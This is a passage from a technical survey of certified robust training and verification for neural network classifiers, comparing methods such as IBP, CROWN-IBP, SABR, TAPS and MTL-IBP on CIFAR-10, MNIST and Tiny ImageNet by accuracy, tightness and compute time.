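| 10 | 0.969 | 48 s | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 15 | 0.914 | 64 s | 13 s | timed out |
| 20 | 0.930 | 206 s | 10.4 s | timed out |
| 40 | 0.918 | 1,209 s | 163 s | timed out |

α,β-CROWN is a leading verifier that combines linear bounds with splitting. Its time rose from 0.4 seconds at 5 inputs to more than two hours at 10, while the semidefinite proof at 10 inputs took 2.4 seconds. The two verifiers checked the same trained networks, so the difference comes entirely from the method of proof. These networks had been trained to satisfy the semidefinite bound, however, which may favour it.

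The training times probably understate the total effort, because they appear to be for single runs and Soletskyi and Dalrymple also searched over five settings to find the best network at each size. They report no training time or accuracy for an unconstrained network of the same size.

Accuracy also makes the networks look slightly better than they are. Half of the points are on the inner sphere, and the networks classify all of those correctly, so every error is on the outer sphere. An accuracy of 0.914 means they mislabel about 17% of outer points. A network that labelled every point "inner" would have perfect recall and an accuracy of 0.5.

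A perfect classifier would satisfy the property, so the property does not conflict with the data. The intrinsic loss is therefore zero, and the mistakes come from conservatism or optimisation. Soletskyi and Dalrymple found evidence for both. When a network did become perfect and safe, its weights were so large that neither the semidefinite bound nor linear bounds could prove it was safe, so the method has to reject such networks. Enforcing the output limit too strictly from the start held the output near zero and made high accuracy difficult to reach.

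### From a ball to a box

Soletskyi and Dalrymple repeated the experiment with the surfaces of two boxes in place of the two spheres. The required region became the inner box, where every input lies between −1 and 1. Accuracy was 0.986 with two inputs, 0.881 with three, 0.825 with four and 0.617 with five. With five inputs, the network correctly classified only about 23% of the points on the outer surface, assuming it classified the whole inner class correctly. Each run had 20,000 iterations, four times the number needed for the ball with five inputs.

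The ball and the box differ in how far a point can be from the centre. With d inputs, the squares of the inputs add up to at most 1 in the ball, but can add up to d in the box because each square can reach 1. For wide networks with random weights, Soletskyi and Dalrymple proved that the semidefinite bound stays roughly constant on the ball as d grows, but may grow with √d on the box. Linear bounds grow at least in proportion to d on both.

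Some of that growth is real, because the corners of the box are √d from the centre. The gap between the bound and the highest output an attack found is more informative. It hardly changed with d on the ball, but it grew on the box, and training widened it.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the bound becomes too imprecise to guide training. If it overestimates the highest output by 2, training must push the true maximum down to −2 before the bound reaches zero. The output must then rise above zero before the outer surface, which is only 0.3 further out. Such a steep rise needs large weights, which loosen the bound again. The box task may also be harder to learn even without the constraint, and an unconstrained baseline would have shown whether it is.

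They propose two remedies. The first uses tighter bounds from sum-of-squares methods, which extend the semidefinite approach. The second splits the region and computes a semidefinite bound on each piece. Both would probably allow a better fit on the box but require more computation in every step.

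## Certified training: how it bounds the worst case and how long it takes

Soletskyi and Dalrymple's largest network had about 20,000 parameters, while CNN7, the usual test network in certified training, has more than 10 million. Certified training can handle networks of this size because it aims for a narrower guarantee, robustness in a small neighbourhood of each input, and gets most of its bounds from interval arithmetic, which takes less computation.

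### The min-max problem

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the highest-scoring class. It is robust at an input within radius ε if its prediction stays correct whenever each coordinate of the input changes by at most ε. Most of the figures below come from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. With ε = 2/255, each value can change by up to two of the 255 brightness steps in that range.

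Unconstrained training minimises the loss on the images as they are. Robust training minimises the worst loss in each image's neighbourhood:

minimise, over the weights, the average of [max over δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)], where no coordinate of δ exceeds ε in size.

Robust training is a min-max problem. The inner part finds the change to each image that most increases the loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Solving the inner part exactly is NP-hard, so training has to estimate the worst loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains that adversarial training uses a lower bound on this loss, while certified training traditionally uses an upper bound.

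A network with one input and two classes shows the difference. Let the margin be the correct class's score minus the other class's score, so that the prediction is right when the margin is positive. The usual loss is then log(1 + e^(−margin)). Suppose the margin is

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1.5 − |x|. At x = 0 with ε = 1, the lowest margin is 0.5, so the network is robust there. The true worst loss is 0.474.

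### Why adversarial training gives no proof

Adversarial training alters each training input to raise the network's loss, then trains the network on the altered inputs. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the neighbourhood of the input and takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the neighbourhood, PGD returns to the nearest point inside it. It takes a set number of these steps, and often repeats the search from several random starting points.

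In the example, an attack that starts at x = 0.3 and takes one step of 0.4 reaches x = 0.7, where the loss is 0.371, below the worst loss. A second step would overshoot to 1.1, be moved back to the limit at x = 1, and find the worst case. But the attack does not establish that this is the worst case, and in a real network it can easily stop at a lower peak. A failed attack therefore does not prove that the network is robust.

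In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) put the main training methods into one library and tuned them all under the same conditions. Their PGD-trained network for CIFAR-10 withstood strong attacks on 72% of test images at ε = 2/255. But when they tried to certify the first ten images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, the verifier could not prove robustness for any. The network may well be robust at several of these images, but proving it would take too long.

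### Bounding the loss with IBP and CROWN-IBP

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies interval arithmetic to the whole neighbourhood. It then calculates the loss from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. In the example, interval arithmetic again gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum of the two neurons, so the lowest margin is −0.5 and the loss is 0.974.

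That figure is a valid upper bound, though it is about twice the true worst loss. If training pushes the bound down far enough, the true worst loss must also be low. Gradient descent can lower the bound by improving the scores or by moving to weights that keep the intervals narrow, so the trained network is much easier to verify than an ordinary one. A batch takes about twice as long as in unconstrained training, because IBP computes both the centre and the half-width of every interval.

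CROWN-IBP adds a tighter bound on the final output. It uses IBP to find the range of each hidden neuron, then replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it over that range. For x between −1 and 1, the upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The x terms cancel, so the two lines add up to 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, and the bound on the loss equals the true worst loss of 0.474. In a deep network, CROWN-IBP substitutes such lines backwards from the output to the input. The original version did this separately for every class. A later technique, loss fusion, bounds the loss directly, so the time no longer grows with the number of classes.

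Tighter bounds do not reliably produce better networks, partly because they make the loss harder to minimise. Recent methods therefore keep interval bound propagation (IBP) and combine it with adversarial attacks.

### Combining bounds with attacks

SABR first runs a PGD attack, then applies IBP to a small box around the point the attack found. If the attack in the example stops at 0.7 and the box extends 0.2 on either side, the intervals cover only x from 0.5 to 0.9. The second neuron is always 0 there, so the lowest margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.437. This is closer to the true value than IBP's 0.974 but slightly below it, so SABR's loss is not a valid upper bound.

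TAPS splits the network at a middle layer. It uses IBP to calculate a box of possible values at that layer, then runs PGD attacks within the box on the remaining layers. IBP tends to overestimate the worst loss and the attacks tend to underestimate it, so the errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for every class, which can be very slow. The STAPS variant starts from SABR's small box instead of the full neighbourhood.

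MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of two losses:

(1 − τ) × loss under attack + τ × IBP loss.

For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues chose τ = 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and τ = 0.5 at ε = 8/255. In the example, the first weight gives a loss of 0.377, which is below the true worst loss, and the second gives 0.673, which is above it. At the smaller radius, MTL-IBP is almost entirely adversarial training, with just enough IBP to keep the network verifiable.

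A newer method of this kind, AD-CERT, changes the adversarial part by adding a "teacher" network, which Melis and colleagues first train adversarially. They then train a second network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the unaltered ones, while also minimising the IBP loss. Each batch takes as long as IBP and PGD combined, plus one forward pass through the teacher. Training the teacher takes additional time.

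### Why training needs a warm-up

Training with IBP at the full radius from the start is unstable and can diverge or settle on a useless network. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) identified two causes in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*.

The first problem is that the intervals widen rapidly from layer to layer. With random starting weights, a layer with n inputs multiplies the average interval width by n/2 times the average size of a weight. Under Xavier initialisation, a common way of choosing starting weights, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. After several such layers, the bound on the loss is almost meaningless.

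The second cause is that training switches off too many neurons. If a ReLU neuron's input is negative throughout the neighbourhood, its output there is 0, so its interval has no width. Switching neurons off is therefore an easy way to tighten the bound, but it leaves fewer neurons for telling the classes apart.

A warm-up reduces both problems. The network trains normally for a short time, then ε rises gradually from zero to its target. Early versions of IBP and CROWN-IBP used 3,200 training epochs on CIFAR-10, and a later version of CROWN-IBP used 2,000, including 900 for the warm-up.

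Shi and colleagues cut the total to 160 epochs, with ε rising during 80 of them. They chose starting weights that keep the average interval width constant from layer to layer, added batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales values, after every layer, and penalised wide intervals and inactive neurons during the warm-up. Training took 9,512 seconds on one GPU, compared with about 162,000 GPU-seconds for the original IBP schedule and about 209,000 for the 2,000-epoch version of CROWN-IBP. They estimate that their method reduces training time by a factor of 20 to 60 overall, and their best network still had a slightly lower certified error than these earlier ones.

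Shortening training too far worsens the fit. When Shi and colleagues cut training from 160 epochs to 70, the average error on unaltered test images rose from 51.7% to 56.6%. The network and method were the same, so the poorer fit seems to come from the shorter optimisation.

Mao and colleagues trained for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 240 at ε = 8/255, with about half of them for the warm-up. The best length also depends on the task. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that SABR did better with a longer rise in ε on CIFAR-10 but a shorter one on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of images in 200 classes.

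### Measured training times

Mao and colleagues estimate the time per batch as a multiple of T, the time for an unconstrained forward and backward pass. M is the total number of attack steps, including restarts. They also report measured times, shown here for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

| Method | Estimated time per batch | Training time | Training time relative to IBP | Certification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
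| Unconstrained | T | not reported | – | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | (M + 1)T | 28,000 s | 2.3 | not reported |
| IBP | 2T | 12,000 s | 1 | 130,000 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 4T | 27,000 s | 2.3 | 190,000 s |
| SABR | (M + 2)T | 24,000 s | 2.0 | 160,000 s |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 36,000 s | 3.0 | 270,000 s |
| TAPS | depends on the split | 110,000 s | 9.2 | 110,000 s |
| STAPS | depends on the split | 45,000 s | 3.8 | 300,000 s |

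CROWN-IBP took 2.3 times as long as IBP, close to the estimate of twice as long. For methods with attacks, the estimates are far too high. The default attack at this radius has eight steps and three restarts, so M = 24 and SABR should take 26T per batch, or 13 times as long as IBP, but it took only twice as long. Even with a single run of eight steps, the estimate would be five times as long as IBP. SABR was also faster than plain adversarial training, although by the formula it should take T longer per batch.

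The gap seems to come from the attack steps. At ε = 8/255, MTL-IBP used only one step per restart, because Mao and colleagues found that more steps lowered its certified accuracy. The formula then gives 2.5 times IBP's training time if M counts the three restarts, but the measured ratio was 2.0. Either an attack step is much faster than a full training pass, or the timed runs used fewer steps than the published settings. An attack step may save some time because it does not have to update the weights.

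For TAPS, the estimate is 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t), where K is the number of classes and t is the part of T spent on the layers that IBP handles. The estimate therefore rises as the attacks cover more of the network. TAPS took about nine times as long as IBP at ε = 2/255, where the attacks covered five of the network's six ReLU layers, and three times as long at ε = 8/255, where they covered only one.

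The overall slowdown is harder to judge without a time for unconstrained training, but Shi and colleagues provide one for a similar network on CIFAR-10. On one RTX 2080 Ti, an epoch took 30.0 seconds with unconstrained training, 54.8 with IBP and 78.5 with CROWN-IBP, so IBP took 1.8 times as long and CROWN-IBP 2.6 times as long. Over 160 epochs, unconstrained training would take about 4,800 seconds, compared with 8,748 for IBP without their improvements. The gap may be wider in practice, since an unconstrained network needs no warm-up and may finish in fewer epochs.

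Training times at different radii are not directly comparable either, because Mao and colleagues ran the ε = 2/255 experiments on an NVIDIA L4 and the ε = 8/255 experiments on an RTX 2080 Ti. IBP took 12,000 seconds for 160 epochs on the L4 but 11,000 seconds for 240 epochs on the RTX 2080 Ti.

### Proving robustness after training

A low training loss does not prove anything about a new image. With SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, it may not prove robustness even on the training images, since these methods' losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss. A verifier must therefore check each test image separately. After deployment, when the correct label is unknown, the verifier can prove only that small changes to the image would not alter the prediction.

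Mao and colleagues start with the fastest checks, IBP and then CROWN-IBP, and run a complete verifier called MN-BaB only on the images those checks leave unresolved. MN-BaB uses branch and bound: when its bounds are too loose, it picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and considers the two cases separately, repeating this until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time. Each split can double the number of cases, so Mao and colleagues limit MN-BaB to 1,000 seconds per image.

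In every setting in the table except TAPS, certification took several times as long as training. It took 31 to 83 hours for the 10,000 test images, or 11 to 30 seconds per image on average. At ε = 8/255, it took only 5 to 18 hours.

Training methods differ greatly in how much they depend on the complete verifier. For the network trained with IBP at ε = 2/255, interval bounds alone certified 54.2% of test images, and the full procedure raised this to 56.0%. For MTL-IBP, interval bounds alone certified 0.6% and the full procedure 64.4%. A user who needs a proof for each prediction could therefore get most of the IBP network's proofs almost immediately, but would often have to wait for proofs from the MTL-IBP network.

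The number of neurons the verifier may have to split helps explain this. Around a typical image, between 0.97% and 1.26% of neurons in the IBP network could be either active or inactive, compared with between 1.53% and 3.42% in the MTL-IBP network. The lower figures come from sampling and the upper figures from interval bounds.

The verifier spends much of its time on images that barely affect comparisons between networks. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 on CIFAR-10 and still identified most of the best settings. At ε = 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for their selected MTL-IBP networks, and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures show a six- to sevenfold reduction. They argue that researchers should design training methods for fast verification instead of relying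 on ever longer time limits.

### Tuning

Tuning one of these methods means choosing the learning rate, the warm-up length, the training radius, several regularisation weights and method-specific settings, such as τ in MTL-IBP or the size of SABR's box. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the grid search for CTBench needed up to 250 evaluations per benchmark. On one GPU, 250 IBP runs at 12,000 seconds each would take about 35 days, and the same number of MTL-IBP runs would take about 104 days.

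Kaulen and colleagues used an automated search that chooses which settings to try next based on earlier trials. Each method had 300 trials per benchmark, split into three runs of 100. They searched for a range of compromises between natural and certified accuracy. To save time, they scored each trial with fast verification and ran complete verification only on selected networks at the end. The following times are for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, using H100 GPUs.

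| Method | Tuning time | Average verification time per image |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 96 hours | 7.4 s |
| CROWN-IBP, without loss fusion | 318 hours | 27.1 s |
| SABR | 227 hours | 52.0 s |
| MTL-IBP | 237 hours | 47.4 s |

Verifying one MTL-IBP network on all 10,000 test images took about 132 hours, more than half as long as the whole search. The search took much longer on Tiny ImageNet, at 758 hours for IBP and about 1,500 or more for each of the other methods. Kaulen and colleagues report no tuning time for an unconstrained network, which also needs tuning but has no settings for warm-up, radius or bounds.

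Running fewer trials would save time, and 50 per run usually approximated the final results well. But some important improvements appeared only after 75 trials, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend lowering the verification limit before reducing the number of trials.

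## How much accuracy certified training loses, and why

Researchers judge a certified network by two scores. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no change to the image within radius ε would alter the answer. Unconstrained training optimises only for natural accuracy, and the natural accuracy it reaches is the baseline for measuring any loss.

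### Results beside unconstrained training

Mao and colleagues trained the same network, CNN7, with and without aiming for a guarantee. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and radius | Unconstrained: natural | PGD: natural | IBP: natural / certified | MTL-IBP: natural / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 98.87% / 98.26% | 99.18% / 98.37% |
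| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.54% / 93.80% | 98.74% / 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 78.82% / 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

No other certified method had a higher natural accuracy than MTL-IBP in any of these settings, and MTL-IBP also had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10 it made 2.4 times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the unconstrained network at ε = 2/255, and 5.2 times as many at ε = 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet it gave a quarter fewer correct answers than the unconstrained network. The gap nearly disappeared on MNIST at ε = 0.1, though the error rate still rose from 0.50% to 0.82%. Mao and colleagues attribute the small gap to the network having enough capacity for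 the task. Chance cannot explain the large gaps, since the standard deviation over three runs never exceeded 0.72 points.

Most of the accuracy loss comes from making the network's robustness provable rather than from making the network robust. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, adversarial training with PGD lowered natural accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and certified training with MTL-IBP lowered it by a further 9.9. At ε = 8/255 the two drops were 12.6 and 24.4 points, and on Tiny ImageNet they were 1.2 and 10.8.

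The certified networks did not always resist attacks better, despite their lower accuracy. At 8/255, EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, produced a network with 78.95% natural accuracy that withstood attacks on 42.48% of the test images, compared with 36.02% for the MTL-IBP network. Attacks can miss weaknesses, so 42.48% is only an upper limit on the EDAC network's robustness. But unless the attacks missed a great many weaknesses, CNN7 can be both more accurate and more robust than certified training makes it.

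### What the data and interval bounds allow

Robustness conflicts with the labels only where the neighbourhoods of two differently labelled images overlap. At ε = 8/255, this would require a frog and an aeroplane to differ by at most 16 brightness steps in each of their 3,072 colour values. That is unlikely unless one is mislabelled, so the unavoidable loss of accuracy on these images is probably small. Learning a robust classifier from 50,000 examples may still be harder than learning an ordinary one.

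Interval bounds do not rule out a good fit in principle either. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, cite a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that ReLU networks certifiable with interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The earlier network for |x| gives an idea of how this is possible. Interval arithmetic puts its upper limit on [−1, 1] at 2 instead of 1. One more ReLU neuron turns the formula into

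1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)),

which still equals |x| on [−1, 1]. The sum of the two inner neurons lies between 0 and 2 according to interval arithmetic, so the outer neuron's input lies between −1 and 1 and its output between 0 and 1. The upper limit on the whole expression is then 1, which is exact.

The improvement does not extend to every range: on [−0.5, 0.5], the new network still gets a limit of 1, although |x| never exceeds 0.5 there. Mirman and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic cannot be precise for functions with points of non-invertibility, such as the turning point of |x| at 0. This is compatible with the result of Baader and colleagues, who find a network for a given function and desired precision, because the three-point theorem described earlier shows that, for a given network, there is a specification that interval bounds cannot prove. Neither result gives a way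 to train a good network of a practical size.

Mao, Müller and colleagues also cite a result showing that, if the network is wide enough, IBP training reaches a global optimum of the IBP loss with high probability. The network that reaches this optimum may still not have the best natural accuracy.

Some images seem to be hard for every certified method. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues counted 2,350 test images out of 10,000 that none of six certified networks could classify with a proof, and 4,311 that all six could. If the networks had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 35 and 507. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty. However, all six training methods use interval bounds, so the networks could also be failing on the same images because the methods are conservative in the same way.

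### Exact interval bounds restrict the weights

Interval bounds are loose when different paths through a network cancel, as in the earlier example of x − x. Suppose two hidden neurons compute 3x and x, and the output is their difference, 2x. If x can move by ε in either direction, the output can move by 2ε, but interval arithmetic gives 4ε. Mao, Müller and colleagues call the ratio of the smallest valid width to the interval width *propagation tightness*, which is 0.5 here. Interval bounds are exact when the ratio is 1 and almost useless when it is near 0.

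They proved that a two-layer linear network can have a tightness of 1 only if, for each pair of an input and an output, every route between them has the same sign, so that nothing cancels. This is less strict than making all the weights positive, but it still greatly limits what the network can compute.

In a network with two inputs, two outputs and no zero weights, each hidden neuron has four routes running through it, one from each input to each output. Together the routes use each of the neuron's four weights twice, so the product of their signs is always positive. The bounds are exact only if each route has the same sign through every hidden neuron. The signs of the four overall effects then also have a positive product, so any three determine the fourth. A network with exact bounds therefore cannot output both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs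 can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10. Setting some weights to zero can avoid this restriction, but the hidden neurons then combine fewer inputs.

Networks start far from this condition. With random weights, tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the width and falls exponentially with depth. It is about 0.056 for a hidden layer of 500 neurons. IBP training has to raise it, which means removing cancellations that an unconstrained network can use.

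Mao, Müller and colleagues measured the result on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer network, for which they give no unconstrained baseline. They computed tightness for very small changes around each input, where a ReLU network behaves like a linear one. IBP-R uses interval bounds only as a weak regulariser, and its accuracy figures come from earlier work.

| Method | Tightness at 2/255 | Natural / certified at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 | Natural / certified at 8/255 |
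|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% / – | 0.007 | 69.3% / – |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% / 31.0% |

Natural accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. At 2/255, certified accuracy also falls, so IBP restricts the weights far more than the guarantee requires. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy, so the loss of natural accuracy yields some additional proofs.

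The restriction grows with ε because the penalty for cancellation also grows. In the example, interval arithmetic widens the output by 2ε more than necessary in each direction. Training gains almost nothing by removing this excess when ε is tiny, but when ε is large, the excess can determine whether the bound proves the answer. When Mao, Müller and colleagues trained a small network with IBP at radii up to 0.05, its tightness rose to 0.98, whereas PGD training barely changed the tightness.

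The accuracy loss depends most on the size of the box that training passes through the network, which need not match the radius of the guarantee. SABR uses a smaller box and so restricts the weights less. When Mao, Müller and colleagues shrank that box at ε = 2/255, natural and certified accuracy both rose until the box was about 40% of the full radius. Below that size, natural accuracy can keep rising while certified accuracy drops, because the verifier can no longer prove robustness for as many inputs. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern for several methods in CTBench. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had a tightness close to 0, but at large radii there was no clear relationship between tightness and certified accuracy.

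### Inactive neurons

Shi and colleagues observed that certified training can also tighten its bounds by switching neurons off. Mao and colleagues found that 43% of neurons in the unconstrained network were active on unaltered MNIST images and 36% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so a good classifier can leave most of its neurons inactive on any one image.

The comparison by Mao and colleagues makes inactive neurons a less convincing cause of poor fit than weight restrictions. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP but were still more accurate. At ε = 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP and again had higher natural accuracy. Mao and colleagues conclude that a good method may need to adapt, keeping neurons active when the task requires them. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, adversarial training did this, but no certified method did. Inactive neurons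 are hard to reactivate, so switching off too many early in training may cause lasting damage.

### Why tighter bounds often train worse

Training with tighter bounds often gives a worse fit than training with loose interval bounds, even though loose bounds restrict the weights so much. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, first applied several relaxations to an ordinary MNIST network and scored how much each could certify over a range of radii. They then trained networks with each relaxation and measured certified accuracy at ε = 0.3.

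| Relaxation | Tightness score on an ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds alone | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tightness score in this table is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, not the ratio used in the previous sections. CROWN applies the straight-line bounds of CROWN-IBP at every layer, while hBox and DeepZ bound each ReLU differently.

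hBox did 3.1 points worse than IBP because of a failure in training, not because its bounds are more conservative. Its bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's, so it certifies every example that IBP certifies on the same network. The best network for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best network for IBP, as Jovanović and colleagues proved for any such pair of relaxations, but training failed to find it.

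One obstacle to certified training is that the bounds it optimises can be discontinuous in the network's parameters. Balauca, Müller and colleagues demonstrate this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) with a single neuron, ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1. When the sign of x + w is uncertain, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by either zero or x + w, whichever gives the relaxation a smaller area. For w between −1 and 0, it chooses zero, and the lower bound on the output is 1, which is exact. Once w rises above 0, it chooses x + w, and the lower bound becomes w, a sudden drop from 1 to nearly 0.

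At w = 0.1, the CROWN bound is therefore 0.1. Lowering w to 0 would make it jump to 1, but gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, where the bound increases with w, so it raises w and moves away from the better solution. Interval arithmetic gives the exact bound of 1 throughout, so it is tighter than CROWN here, although CROWN is usually the tighter of the two.

Jovanović and colleagues show that CROWN, CROWN-IBP bounds and hBox all have such jumps. They identify sensitivity as the second obstacle. Under some relaxations, a small change in the weights changes the loss in a complicated way, which creates more local minima where training can get stuck. They tried modifying the relaxations to remove these problems, but improving one property often made another worse.

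### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues instead keep the tight relaxation and smooth the loss by averaging it over many copies of the current weights, each slightly altered by noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that the smoothed loss has no jumps and is differentiable everywhere, as long as the original loss does not grow too quickly. Its slope is also limited if the weights stay within fixed bounds, and its local minima are less sharp.

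In the one-neuron example, smoothing with σ = 0.25 reverses the slope at w = 0.1. Some of the altered copies fall below zero, where the bound is 1, so the average rises as w falls. The gradient therefore points towards the better solution.

σ can be too small or too large. In a small convolutional network, σ = 0.000001 left an unwanted local minimum in place, and σ = 0.00005 removed it. A value of 0.0005 made the loss almost flat and removed the useful minimum as well.

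Balauca and colleagues then compared certified accuracy with and without smoothing. Smoothing raised it from 90.04% to 91.88% for training with CROWN, but lowered it from 91.23% to 90.46% for IBP. This put CROWN ahead of IBP, though its lead over IBP without smoothing was only 0.65 points. Smoothing can therefore recover part of the fit lost to optimisation, but estimating the average it uses takes several evaluations of the network. A version that needs no gradients reached 91.53% with CROWN, and the version that uses gradients was up to 40 times faster.

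### Is the loss of accuracy underfitting?

Some of the lost accuracy could come from overfitting instead. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted heavily, so they increased L1 regularisation, a penalty on the total size of the weights, until the networks performed roughly as well on the validation images as on the training images.

They publish no training accuracies, but we can estimate them from that match. The IBP network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 classified 67.49% of unaltered test images correctly, so its training accuracy was probably not much higher. The unconstrained network correctly classified 91.27% of images it had never seen. Unless the match was very rough, the IBP network underfits, because it fits its training data worse than the unconstrained network fits new data.

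Overfitting seems to account for only a small part of the gap here. Without L1 regularisation, the IBP network had 67.81% natural and 55.45% certified accuracy. The best setting raised certified accuracy by about half a point and slightly lowered natural accuracy. Stronger regularisation reduced both. At ε = 8/255, all six certified methods did best with no L1 regularisation, though adversarial training still used a little. One would expect this if interval bounds were already restricting the weights too much.

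More direct evidence comes from the training images. Mao, Müller and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 with IBP at ε = 2/255 and measured the share of training images that interval bounds could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, while tightness rose, although added layers should make a network more flexible and improve its fit to the training data. The deeper networks needed stronger restrictions to keep their bounds from growing too wide, and they fitted less well as a result. The paper shows these results only as curves and includes no unconstrained networks for comparison.

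### Wider networks and extra data

Widening the network helps, unlike deepening it. When Mao, Müller and colleagues increased the width of CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard size, the share of training images that were certified rose steadily, with diminishing returns.

One reason is that a narrow layer can preserve individual points but widens the boxes around them. Suppose the data vary in only k independent directions, although each input has many more coordinates. A linear layer with k neurons can compress each point, and the next layer can restore it exactly. But for k = 100 and a very large number of inputs, the box that interval arithmetic returns is on average about 64 times as wide as the original, and even the smallest possible box is about 8 times as wide. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this by passing each coordinate through separately.

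The gains on test images were small. The next table compares the standard CNN7 with one twice as wide.

| Dataset, radius and method | Standard width: natural / certified | Double width: natural / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, IBP | 67.93% / 55.85% | 68.06% / 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, IBP-R | 78.43% / 60.87% | 80.46% / 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 79.89% / 63.28% |
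| CIFAR-10, 8/255, IBP | 47.35% / 34.17% | 47.83% / 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, SABR | 50.78% / 34.12% | 51.56% / 34.95% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, SABR | 28.63% / 21.21% | 28.97% / 21.36% |

Mao, Müller and colleagues write that extra width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but their own figures for IBP at 8/255 show a slight fall. They also point out that the gains match several years of progress in training methods. Most of the gap to the unconstrained accuracy of 91.27% still remains.

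Kaulen and colleagues got more mixed results when they tuned each architecture separately on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The wide CNN7 did very well, but for SABR, the standard CNN7 produced more than half of the best compromises between natural and certified accuracy. A five-layer network produced one of the best compromises for MTL-IBP and one for CROWN-IBP. The researchers limited verification to 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

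These experiments do not show how extra training data would affect accuracy. CTBench and Kaulen et al. both trained on the standard images, with random flips and crops on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and did not add generated images.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Every certified training method has settings that trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy, so one pair of scores is a poor summary of the method. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared the methods' Pareto fronts, which contain the settings for which no other setting does better on one score without doing worse on the other.

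Kaulen and colleagues' search often found better settings than those in the literature. The table compares the CTBench results with selected points from the new fronts. The unconstrained figures come from CTBench because Kaulen and colleagues report none.

| Dataset, radius and method | Unconstrained: natural | CTBench: natural / certified | New settings: natural / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, IBP | 91.27% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
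| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 91.27% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, SABR | 91.27% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, MTL-IBP | 91.27% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, IBP | 91.27% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, MTL-IBP | 91.27% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
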